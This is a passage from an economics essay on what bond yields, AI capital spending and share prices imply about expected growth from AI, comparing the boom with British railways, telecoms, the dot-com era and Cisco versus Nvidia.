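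Greater uncertainty about long-run growth seems to have played little part in the fall in rates. Such uncertainty would be expected to lower rates more for distant periods than for nearer ones, because a mistake about yearly growth compounds over time, but rates fell by about the same amount for each period.

The implied changes are hard to believe when added together. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, which is most of the 1.8% that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish assumed without transformative AI. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, which is possible only if investors had initially thought such an outcome quite likely. Investors would also have lowered their expectations mostly when models were better than forecasters expected.

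Andrews and Farboodi first posted the paper in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. That version covered releases from 2023 and 2024, including some from DeepSeek. At the time, they interpreted the falls as a sign of lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed".

The 2026 version adds a year of releases, moves DeepSeek to a separate check and distinguishes good news from bad. It concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and leaves open whether they expect faster or slower growth. This more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because "disappointment" does not explain why rates fell mainly on good news.

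### Safer government debt

The interest-rate rule assumes that the government is certain to repay its debt. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth may lower yields by making repayment safer. When the economy grows, tax revenue rises with it, but much government spending does not. The essay uses official budget estimates in which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

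By the essay's calculation, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points, even after allowing for the higher interest rates that faster growth would bring. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the releases in the 2025 study. On these figures, a rise of about 0.013 points in expected growth would explain the fall. That is a smaller and more believable change than a 0.049-point drop in expected growth, and one would expect a rise after good news about AI. But the estimate may be less precise than it looks, since the essay elsewhere gives the yield change for the same scenario as 1.01 points.

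The explanation also depends on Congress. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s, and politicians could use up an AI windfall the same way. According to the economist Scott Sumner, Halperin doubts that AI would solve the public debt problem.

Other prices offer little evidence that investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower. If they had, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the good-news releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, and it did not. However, AI might have made companies safer too, which would have kept the gap from widening.

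### Gains that go to savers

Yields could also fall because of who benefits from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may save more because they expect to lose their wages and consume less.

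In Ricardo Caballero's version, interest rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer. AI raises the value of shares owned by wealthy households, which save a larger part of their wealth than others do. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would only weaken the rise in rates. If a small group expected to become very rich, its members would want to borrow against that future wealth, and they would have enough money to dominate the market. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI's winners would spend their gains quickly or keep saving, and how many other people would save because they feared for their jobs. Sumner thinks the models in which rates fall make implausible assumptions about income. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*,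 from the large bond investment firm PIMCO, treats those assumptions as more plausible and suggests that precautionary saving and better public finances may lower rates in the medium term, even if AI raises growth later.

The fiscal and savings explanations account for why yields fall after good news, but not for why they did not rise around releases when the Metaculus forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus forecast, of the chance of human-level AI before 2040, still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases. Almost all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023.

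### The opposite result for open-weight models

All the flagship models in the main 2026 sample are closed rather than open-weight. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Fifteen trading days after a release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points if the model was closed and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open-weight. Across all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

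This difference between open and closed models is hard to explain if investors are responding to AI progress itself, because the two use similar technology. Björkegren found no consistent difference between stronger and weaker models or, among open models, between Chinese models and others. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's central result.

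The fiscal explanation fits this pattern poorly, because useful open-weight models should also raise growth and tax revenue. Slower expected growth could explain both results only if investors thought closed models would slow growth and open ones would raise it. The savings explanation fits more easily. Closed models may concentrate profits among a few wealthy owners who save much of the gain, while open-weight models let many businesses share it. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would raise yields without any change in saving.

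His result is less certain for open models than for closed ones, because in some of his tests the rise in yields after open releases was hard to distinguish from their general trend. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open-weight, yields still fell around good news, though the evidence was weaker. The savings explanation therefore fits the widest range of results, but its main advantage over the fiscal explanation depends on the least certain of those results.

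## What AI share prices and spending imply about growth

People who fear for their wages may buy government bonds and push yields down, so yields can be low even if investors expect AI to raise growth a lot. Company spending looks like more direct evidence of expected growth, because companies lose money if they build data centres that nobody needs. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

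### From spending to productivity

If companies require a return of 15% a year on AI equipment that loses 25% of its value each year, every dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. Companies find the best uses first, so they stop buying when another dollar of equipment would earn less than 40 cents. If AI becomes more productive, each dollar earns more, and companies buy more equipment until the last dollar earns 40 cents again.

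Wachter and Wachter use a standard formula for the AI sector's output, where K is the value of its equipment and z is its productivity:

Output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Under this formula, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If companies want twice as much equipment, they must think AI has become twice as productive. This holds whatever return they require, as long as that return stays the same.

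In 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital expenditure, enough to maintain $620 billion of equipment at 25% depreciation. Wachter and Wachter put the same companies' spending for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. About $1,405 billion of that replaces worn-out equipment. The other $1,047 billion raises the stock of equipment to $1,667 billion, or 2.7 times its old level, so the implied rise in AI productivity is also 2.7-fold.

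That figure is based on spending of $1,090 billion in 2027, a year for which none of the five companies had published a plan. If they spent no more in 2027 than the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied gain would be 2.4-fold. If the equipment lost only 15% of its value each year, the gain would be 2.2-fold. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the companies did all their expanding in 2024, although most of the spending comes later. In slides presented in May 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the gain at 3.4-fold to 5-fold if the expansion comes at the end.

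The 2022 figure also includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If half of the total was unrelated and stayed constant, the implied gain would be 4.4-fold, but in a sector half as large. The effect on the whole economy would be the same, so that estimate is more robust than the 2.7-fold gain.

### Three paths to 2030

In the model, the AI sector starts at about 3% of American output and the rest of the economy gains nothing from AI, so a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity adds about 5% to gross domestic product (GDP). Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

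| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%, and more than half of it comes from the singularity scenario. But only the initial boom comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50% because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and they assumed that any new boom would match the previous one. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the two higher scenarios as unlikely extremes and recommends the moderate one for decisions. That is sensible, although the model gives the higher scenarios a combined probability of 75%.

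Jessica Wachter compared the moderate scenario's yearly growth to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026). She said the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly as much as their productivity by 2030 to justify the investment. She also agreed that the model probably understates growth because it ignores the benefits to businesses in other industries, such as a law firm that works faster with AI.

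Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of further booms after 2030. They assume that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, which is the 2.7% available on inflation-protected bonds plus 5% for the risk of owning shares. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends equal to 1.06% of their share prices, so the other 7% must come from dividend growth. Since each boom adds 169% to AI productivity, a 4% chance of one each year produces average growth of about 7%.

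This step is much weaker than the calculation from spending because it attributes all the expected growth in dividends to AI. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the chance of a boom falls to 3%. If instead investors require only 3% extra return for the risk of holding shares, the chance falls to 2.7%. With both changes, it falls to 1.6%.

### If the companies are wrong or defending themselves

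The paper assumes that companies invest rationally, as Jessica Wachter acknowledged on the call. Its equations also show what would happen if companies bought the equipment and AI then fell short of their expectations.

| Actual rise in AI productivity | Return on the last dollar invested | GDP added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold, as expected | 15% | 5.2% |
| 1.8-fold, half the expected gain | 6% | 3.4% |
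| None | −4% | 1.2% |

The top row is slightly below the paper's 5.4% because it leaves out equipment bought in the hope of later booms. In the middle row, AI still adds a good deal to the economy, but shareholders earn far less than they required. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter therefore call their estimate an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic. They also call it a lower bound on the gain managers expect, since managers who expect to do better than break even must expect a larger gain.

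Defensive spending is a harder problem for the model. Suppose a company expects a rival's AI to take $30 billion of its yearly profit unless it buys $75 billion of equipment. The purchase is rational because it earns the required 40 cents a year on each dollar. But it only keeps profit where it was, so the model's inference of higher productivity would be wrong. Alphabet may be in this position, given its shareholders' fears about Search.

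Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company separately, assuming that it expects to be the only survivor of the race. The implied gains in AI productivity range from 2-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This calculation allows for overconfidence about winning, but not for the company spending to protect its $30 billion, which would look equally justified in that company's own accounts.

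### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimates AI's effect on productivity from tasks instead of spending. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI made 5% of the economy's tasks 14% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7%, which is about what he first estimated for a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu now expects about 0.55%, with GDP 1% to 1.5% higher.

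Even the moderate scenario adds about four times as much to GDP, and sooner. AI would have to affect roughly a fifth of all tasks to match that scenario with the same saving per task.

Acemoglu's estimate would also mean too little income for the data centres. The GDP gain he estimates, 1% to 1.5%, is worth about $320 billion to $470 billion a year in the United States. In the moderate scenario, the owners of AI equipment alone earn about $440 billion a year more than before the boom. If Acemoglu is right, they can earn that much only by keeping nearly all of the American gain, selling abroad or taking profit from other businesses.

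The two estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu uses savings that researchers have measured on existing tasks, while companies are spending on what they expect AI to do later. He thinks even the measured savings are too high, because most studies chose easy, well-defined tasks. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. Companies that spend on this scale are therefore betting on much more capable AI than his estimate covers. The models of 2026 can do far more than those available when he first made the estimate, so his figure of 5% of tasks now looks low. But nobody has yet measured economy-wide gains close to those needed to justify the spending.

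### What economists and AI experts expect

Most economists expect more growth than Acemoglu does, but much less than in the Wachters' higher scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth over the five years leading up to each date.

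| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which goes beyond what most investors mean by AGI. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Even then, their median forecast for 2050 was only 3.5% growth, with a typical low estimate of 1% and a typical high estimate of 7%.

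Government and private forecasters usually expect growth of about 2% a year over the medium term. The economists' main forecast is half a percentage point higher, and their rapid-progress forecast for 2030 is 1.3 points higher. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario adds 0.8 points a year, which is between those two forecasts. Their transformative scenario adds 2.8 points a year, more than any group's median forecast, even assuming rapid progress.

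*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports why some economists expected capable AI but ordinary growth. They argued that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that some work will still depend on people, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so an investor who correctly predicts AGI's arrival could still be badly wrong about growth.

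The survey is a limited guide to what experts think. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts for a final sample of 121, and only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little. The survey closed before the latest models came out, and it did not include investors, who set share prices.

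### AI shares as insurance

Investors might share these modest forecasts and still pay a great deal for AI shares if they fear that AI will take their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this motive. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, an outline and a set of tests. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the rest, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. He warns that one result, about when people would choose to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the share-price results do not depend on it.

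An example shows why insurance can be expensive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI displaces many workers next year, and that an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to investors as in normal times. An AI share pays $100 in normal times and $300 after displacement, while an ordinary share pays $100 in both cases. Investors discount all payoffs by 10% for the wait.

The AI share pays $102 on average, but investors value it at (0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × 3 × $300) / 1.10, or about $98, so their expected return is 4%. By the same method, the ordinary share is worth about $93 and has an expected return of 8%. Investors who judge the odds correctly still accept a lower return on the AI share because it pays most when they need the money most, just as people buy fire insurance knowing that they will probably lose money on it.

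In Chen's main example, a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household therefore consumes 25% less, while dividends on public AI shares more than triple. The risk is present every year, so its effect on prices accumulates.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
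| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% chance and no extinction risk, the model's equations give an expected return of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on others. Without the insurance motive, meaning that an extra dollar would be worth no more after displacement than before it, AI shares would cost only about 11.8 years of dividends and others about 9.7. AI shares would still cost somewhat more because their dividends might grow faster, but most of the price gap comes from fear of displacement. Extinction risk narrows the gap because investors who don't survive can't benefit from the insurance.

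The argument assumes that the public cannot buy some AI capital, such as founders' stakes, shares in unlisted labs and companies that do not exist yet. If households could own a share of all AI capital, their gains could make up for lost wages, and they would have little reason to pay extra for the few AI shares on sale. Taxes that passed some of the gains to displaced households would lower AI share prices in the same way, even if AI progressed just as fast.

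The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have made some of this capital available. In Chen's model, wider access should reduce the premium on AI shares, perhaps most on those that people had bought as stand-ins for the labs. Access has widened only slightly so far, because Anthropic sold only about 6% of itself in its public offering and OpenAI is still private. People who bought Anthropic's shares as insurance also paid a price that already reflected much of the company's success, while its founders had acquired their stakes long before.

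Chen offers little evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance. He mainly points to the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could also explain that. Share prices in the model also equal far fewer years of dividends than the S&P 500's 94, so the model may help explain why AI shares cost more than others, but not why shares in general are so expensive. Many of the workers with the most to lose own few shares, so the insurance motive can raise prices only if people with substantial savings also fear for their incomes.

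### What spending and prices can identify

The two models differ on the return investors require from AI shares. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom makes people richer, so shares pay most when an extra dollar matters least to them. Investors therefore require a higher return, by as much as three percentage points a year. In Chen's model, the typical investor is poorer when AI shares pay most, so the required return falls.

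Share prices alone therefore cannot show how much growth investors expect, because the growth a price implies depends on the return they require. At the S&P 500's dividend yield of 1.06%, a required return of 8% implies dividend growth of about 7% a year. If the insurance motive lowered the required return to 6%, the same price would imply growth of about 5%. If the risk of booms raised it to 11%, the price would imply about 10%.

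Spending is less sensitive to this problem. If demand for insurance lowered the return that companies must earn on AI equipment from 15% to 12%, they would want about 12% more equipment without any change in AI. The productivity gain implied by their spending would fall only from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold. But spending figures do not separate equipment that will produce something new from equipment that protects old profits, and they are little help in estimating the chance of later booms.

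Chen's model cannot identify that chance either, because a small risk of severe displacement could support the same price as a larger risk of mild displacement. Later returns would not settle the matter. Low returns on AI shares could mean either that investors had knowingly paid for insurance or that they had expected too much of AI.

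## How the boom compares with railways, telecoms and the dot-com years

Today's spending and share prices fit several accounts of what investors believe about AI, and it may take years to learn which is right. We already know how earlier technology booms ended. Investors in British railways, American telecoms and internet companies paid high prices for technologies that did change the economy, but many still lost most of their money.

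### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had two railway booms within ten years, and investors profited from the first. In the mid-1830s they put about £70 million into new lines, and share prices soon collapsed. But the lines opened and attracted traffic, and by 1844 shareholders had earned more than they would have from government bonds. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents this as a rare case of a wildly speculative boom that rewarded its investors.

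People who had warned against railways in the 1830s looked foolish when the second boom, the Railway Mania, began in 1844. Parliament approved 805 miles of line that year, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's budget of £50 million, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the country. Today, 7% of American GDP would be about $2.2 trillion a year.

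Individuals supplied almost all of the money for the British railway boom of the 1840s, and they paid in instalments. Subscribers put down a 10% deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). Someone who paid £2 for a £20 share doubled their money if its price rose by £2, but still owed £18 if the price fell. Share prices peaked in August 1845, two years before construction spending did. Railways still spent more on construction in 1850 than in any year before 1845, because a half-finished line earned nothing.

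By April 1850, Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares had fallen 66% from its peak. The figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) show why. The last column is revenue divided by construction cost.

| Year | Miles in service | Construction cost per mile | Yearly revenue per mile | Revenue per £100 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £35,000 | £3,470 | £9.90 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £31,700 | £2,870 | £9.10 |
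| 1850 | 6,621 | £35,200 | £2,080 | £5.90 |

Total revenue rose by 56% in five years, but the network grew by 161%. The new lines did worse than the averages suggest, because the older ones kept most of their traffic. Promoters had typically promised lines that would cost £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, or £10 for every £100 invested. The lines cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly took in £1,000 to £1,500, or £2.50 to £5 for every £100, before running costs.

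Some companies hid the problem for a while. Suppose a railway had 100 old miles and was building 200 more, of which 150 were open. It could count the profit from all 250 open miles but pay dividends only on the capital behind 150 of them, because shares in a new branch earned nothing until the whole branch opened. But Odlyzko concludes that fraud was not the main cause of the losses, since honest railways that expanded did badly too.

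The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that were issued at £50, rose to £120 and were worth £20 by late 1849. Campbell and Turner found that merchants pledged 30.7% of the capital for new lines, while women and clergymen together pledged 1.2%, even though popular accounts blame the railway mania on amateurs like Brontë. The records list only the original subscribers, some of whom sold before the fall, so they do not show who lost the most. But experienced investors did finance the mania, so the presence of professionals in AI funding rounds is weak evidence that the prices are sound.

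Railway dividends followed share prices up and down. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, reports that established railways paid 4.3% on their shareholders' original capital at the start of 1843, 7.2% in July 1847 and 2.9% at the end of 1850. He argues that share prices reflected dividend prospects and that the episode was not a bubble, while Odlyzko thinks investors ignored good evidence that traffic would fall short.

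Britain kept its new railways whether the supporters or the opponents of the mania were right. By the early 1850s, companies had built about 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the mania, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Both sides had expected Britain to need 20,000 to 30,000 miles, but the network did not reach about 20,000 until around 1920. At a discount rate of 5%, £1 that arrives 75 years late is worth less than three pence.

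### American telecoms, 1996 to 2002

Congress opened the American telephone market to more competition in 1996, when internet traffic was growing fast. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future unusually hard to forecast. Publicly traded telecom companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Telecom investment peaked that year at 1.2% of GDP, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026).

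Executives at the telecom company WorldCom said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is nearly 13-fold growth a year. It was actually doubling roughly every year. Over three years, the claimed rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the actual rate by about eight, so a network built for the claimed rate would be almost empty.

New telecom companies borrowed heavily to build, and some borrowed from their equipment suppliers, so bondholders, banks and suppliers bore much of the loss alongside shareholders. WorldCom's shares fell from about $64 in 1999 to less than $1 before it went bankrupt in July 2002. The investment firm Forstmann Little lost over $1 billion on a single company, McLeodUSA, according to Caslon. The satellite-phone company Iridium invested around $6 billion, went bankrupt within a year of launching its service, and sold for $25 million, less than half a cent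 on the dollar.

In 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the country's fibre-optic lines. This figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than laying extra strands in it, so a sensible company lays many strands that it may not need for years. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* also found that much of the apparent overbuilding was double-counting. If two companies each build 1,000 miles and exchange half their strands, each can advertise a 2,000-mile network, although they have built only 2,000 miles between them. The study concludes that entry was excessive if one counts such swaps and leases, but that physical construction was not.

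The fibre later carried streaming video and cloud computing, often for owners who had bought it cheaply from bankrupt companies. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing that build-out with AI's, concludes that the case for fibre in 2000 proved right. Most of the companies that acted on it first did not survive to benefit.

### Internet shares, 1995 to 2002

Internet companies built much less than telecom companies did. They spent their shareholders' money largely on advertising, staff and selling below cost, so their boom shows up more clearly in share sales than in construction. American companies raised about $65 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, through initial public offerings in 1999, and those shares rose by an average of about 70% on their first day of trading.

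The Nasdaq Composite index, which contained most internet companies, roughly quintupled between 1995 and its peak in March 2000. It then fell 78% by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Savers lost money through technology funds, and employees lost much of what they had expected from their share options. But few people had borrowed to buy internet shares on the scale that households later borrowed to buy homes, and the recession that followed was mild.

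The dot-com companies that failed left few assets behind, although some of their ideas later worked under other owners. Amazon survived, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value. An investor who bought at the peak in December 1999 waited almost ten years to break even, but would by now have made many times their money.

Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's warning that a wave of large listings could signal late-cycle exuberance. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $180 billion from the public in 2026. That is nearly 0.6% of American GDP, almost as large a share of the economy as several hundred companies raised in 1999. Both companies are very different from the typical 1999 listing. Anthropic had $33 billion of revenue in nine months, and its shares closed 17% up on their first day.

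### How large the AI boom is

Estimates of AI spending as a share of GDP differ by a factor of almost three, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|
| Everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital worldwide in 2026 | 2.3% |
| AI and data-centre investment in the United States in 2026, by TS Lombard | About 2% |
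| American AI construction and equipment in early 2026, by Epoch AI | About 0.8% |

The top figure, 2.3%, includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad. Understanding AI estimates that 70% to 75% of big technology companies' capital spending goes to the United States. Counting only that share would lower the figure to about 1.7%. The research firm TS Lombard's estimate comes from Roeloffs (2026), *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*.

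Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) gives the lowest estimate because it is designed to isolate AI spending. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases to the present, attributes only the spending above that trend to AI, and adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. If companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, this method misses some AI spending. All computing infrastructure, AI or not, came to about 1.5% of GDP.

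AI spending has probably passed the telecom peak of 1.2% of GDP, although Epoch AI's narrow measure had not done so in early 2026. It is still far below the peak for American railways, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) puts at 6% of GDP, citing an estimate three times TS Lombard's figure for AI. TS Lombard expects the AI build-out to overtake the nineteenth-century railway boom as America's biggest infrastructure project, which may be true in dollars.

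AI spending has grown faster than investment did in the recent American housing and telecoms booms. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports that forecasters expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or about 0.85 percentage points a year. Housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year in its fastest stretch before 2005, and telecoms investment by about 0.15. Slok warns that AI spending could fall just as fast. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP at the start of 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008, which caused a severe recession.

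Much of the output generated by AI spending, however, is produced outside the United States. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company builds a $100 data centre and spends $60 of that on imported servers, investment rises by $100 but GDP by only $40. At that illustrative import share, a rise in AI spending equal to 0.8% of GDP would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth. Actual imports are certainly large. Net imports of information technology rose by almost half a percent of GDP in the two years to autumn 2025, when Advisor Perspectives put AI investment at 1.3% of GDP.

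Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that technology spending gave an exceptional boost to demand, but that its net contribution to GDP growth was smaller because so much of the hardware came from abroad. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104%. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and plants in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers.

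A collapse in AI spending would therefore do more damage to Taiwanese and Korean exporters, and less to American output, than the gross figures suggest. By contrast, spending on the British railways mostly paid for work at home, and in 1847 railway labourers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one. The United States would still have little growth in other business spending to offset the loss. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports an estimate by the research firm Pantheon that all other business spending on equipment was shrinking.

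Running data centres adds to GDP, separately from building them. Apricitas calculates that computing infrastructure contributed 0.57 percentage points of the American economy's 4.4% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues expect that sales of computing from the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them has. That depends on customers continuing to rent the chips at close to current prices.

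### Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

Cisco made the equipment that directed internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, at about $550 billion. People who think AI is a bubble often compare Nvidia with Cisco, because both sold essential equipment to almost everyone in a boom.

| | Cisco, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.9 billion in the year to July | $96 billion in one quarter |
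| Growth over a year | 55% | More than 100% |
| Market value divided by yearly profit | More than 200 | About 24, if worth $5 trillion |
| Promises to support customers | Roughly $2.4 billion of loans | Up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent |
| Those promises as a share of yearly revenue | About 13% | About 27% |

Nvidia's ratio in the table assumes that the company keeps 55% of its revenue as profit, about what it kept in late 2025. Revenue of $96 billion a quarter would then produce $211 billion in profit a year. A value of $5 trillion, which Nvidia first reached in October 2025, is about 24 times that profit, and $7 trillion would be about 33 times. To be as expensive relative to profit as Cisco was, Nvidia would have to be worth more than $42 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

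Nvidia's growth is also still accelerating. Wang and Chen give its revenue for the previous quarter as $81.6 billion, so sales rose 18% in three months. CoBank's *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning* reports that Nvidia already expected more than $1 trillion in cumulative AI chip revenue through the end of 2027.

Strong orders did not protect Cisco's shareholders. Its sales in the quarter to January 2001 were more than 50% higher than a year earlier, but fell by about 30% in the next quarter. While parts were scarce, some customers had ordered the same equipment from several suppliers, and they cancelled orders once supplies improved. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. Nvidia's customers now face a shortage and have the same reason to order more than they need.

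Cisco's yearly revenue fell only 15% from its peak, while its shares fell by almost 90%. Most of the loss came from investors becoming willing to pay less for each dollar of profit. Cisco's revenue has since tripled, yet its shares did not pass their 2000 high until December 2025.

A drop in profit is a greater risk to Nvidia's shareholders. If profit halved and investors then paid 15 times that profit instead of 24, the shares would fall by 69%. A low price-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the earnings last, and Nvidia's earnings depend on customers repeating very large purchases every year.

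Nvidia looks worse than Cisco on only one measure, its dependence on customers that it supports financially. The $105 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia may never have to pay any of it, but it also has stakes in customers such as CoreWeave. Its largest customers are hyperscalers that do not need its help, and Cisco also sold mostly to established companies. Telecom start-ups were a small part of Cisco's business, but they shared suppliers and customers with the other companies, and their failure reduced demand by much more than their own orders.

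### The booms side by side

The next table combines the telecom and internet booms because they overlapped and shared a stock market. Where measures are not strictly comparable, it gives the nearest equivalent.

| Measure | British railways, 1840s | Telecoms and internet, about 2000 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, share of GDP | 7% | 1.2% (telecoms) | About 2%, before subtracting imports |
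| Price of the whole market, in years of expected profit | — | About 25 | Below 21.6 |
| Price of leading companies | 30 years of dividends (early 1844) | Cisco: over 200 years of profit | Nvidia: about 24 years of profit, if worth $5 trillion |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | — | About 27% | A record, roughly 40% |
| Profitability of leaders | Dividends fell from 7.2% to 2.9% | Cisco profitable, many newcomers not | Nvidia and hyperscalers very profitable, OpenAI not |
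| Debt | Mainly shares paid for in instalments | Heavy borrowing by new networks | Over $680 billion of debt sales by October, plus at least $3 trillion of commitments |
| Use of capacity | Revenue per mile fell 40% in five years | 2.7% of fibre in use | Close to full, by Nvidia's account |
| Life of the main asset | Many decades | Decades for fibre | About six years for servers |
| Revenue growth | 56% in five years | 55% in a year (Cisco) | 56% in a year (the three largest clouds) |

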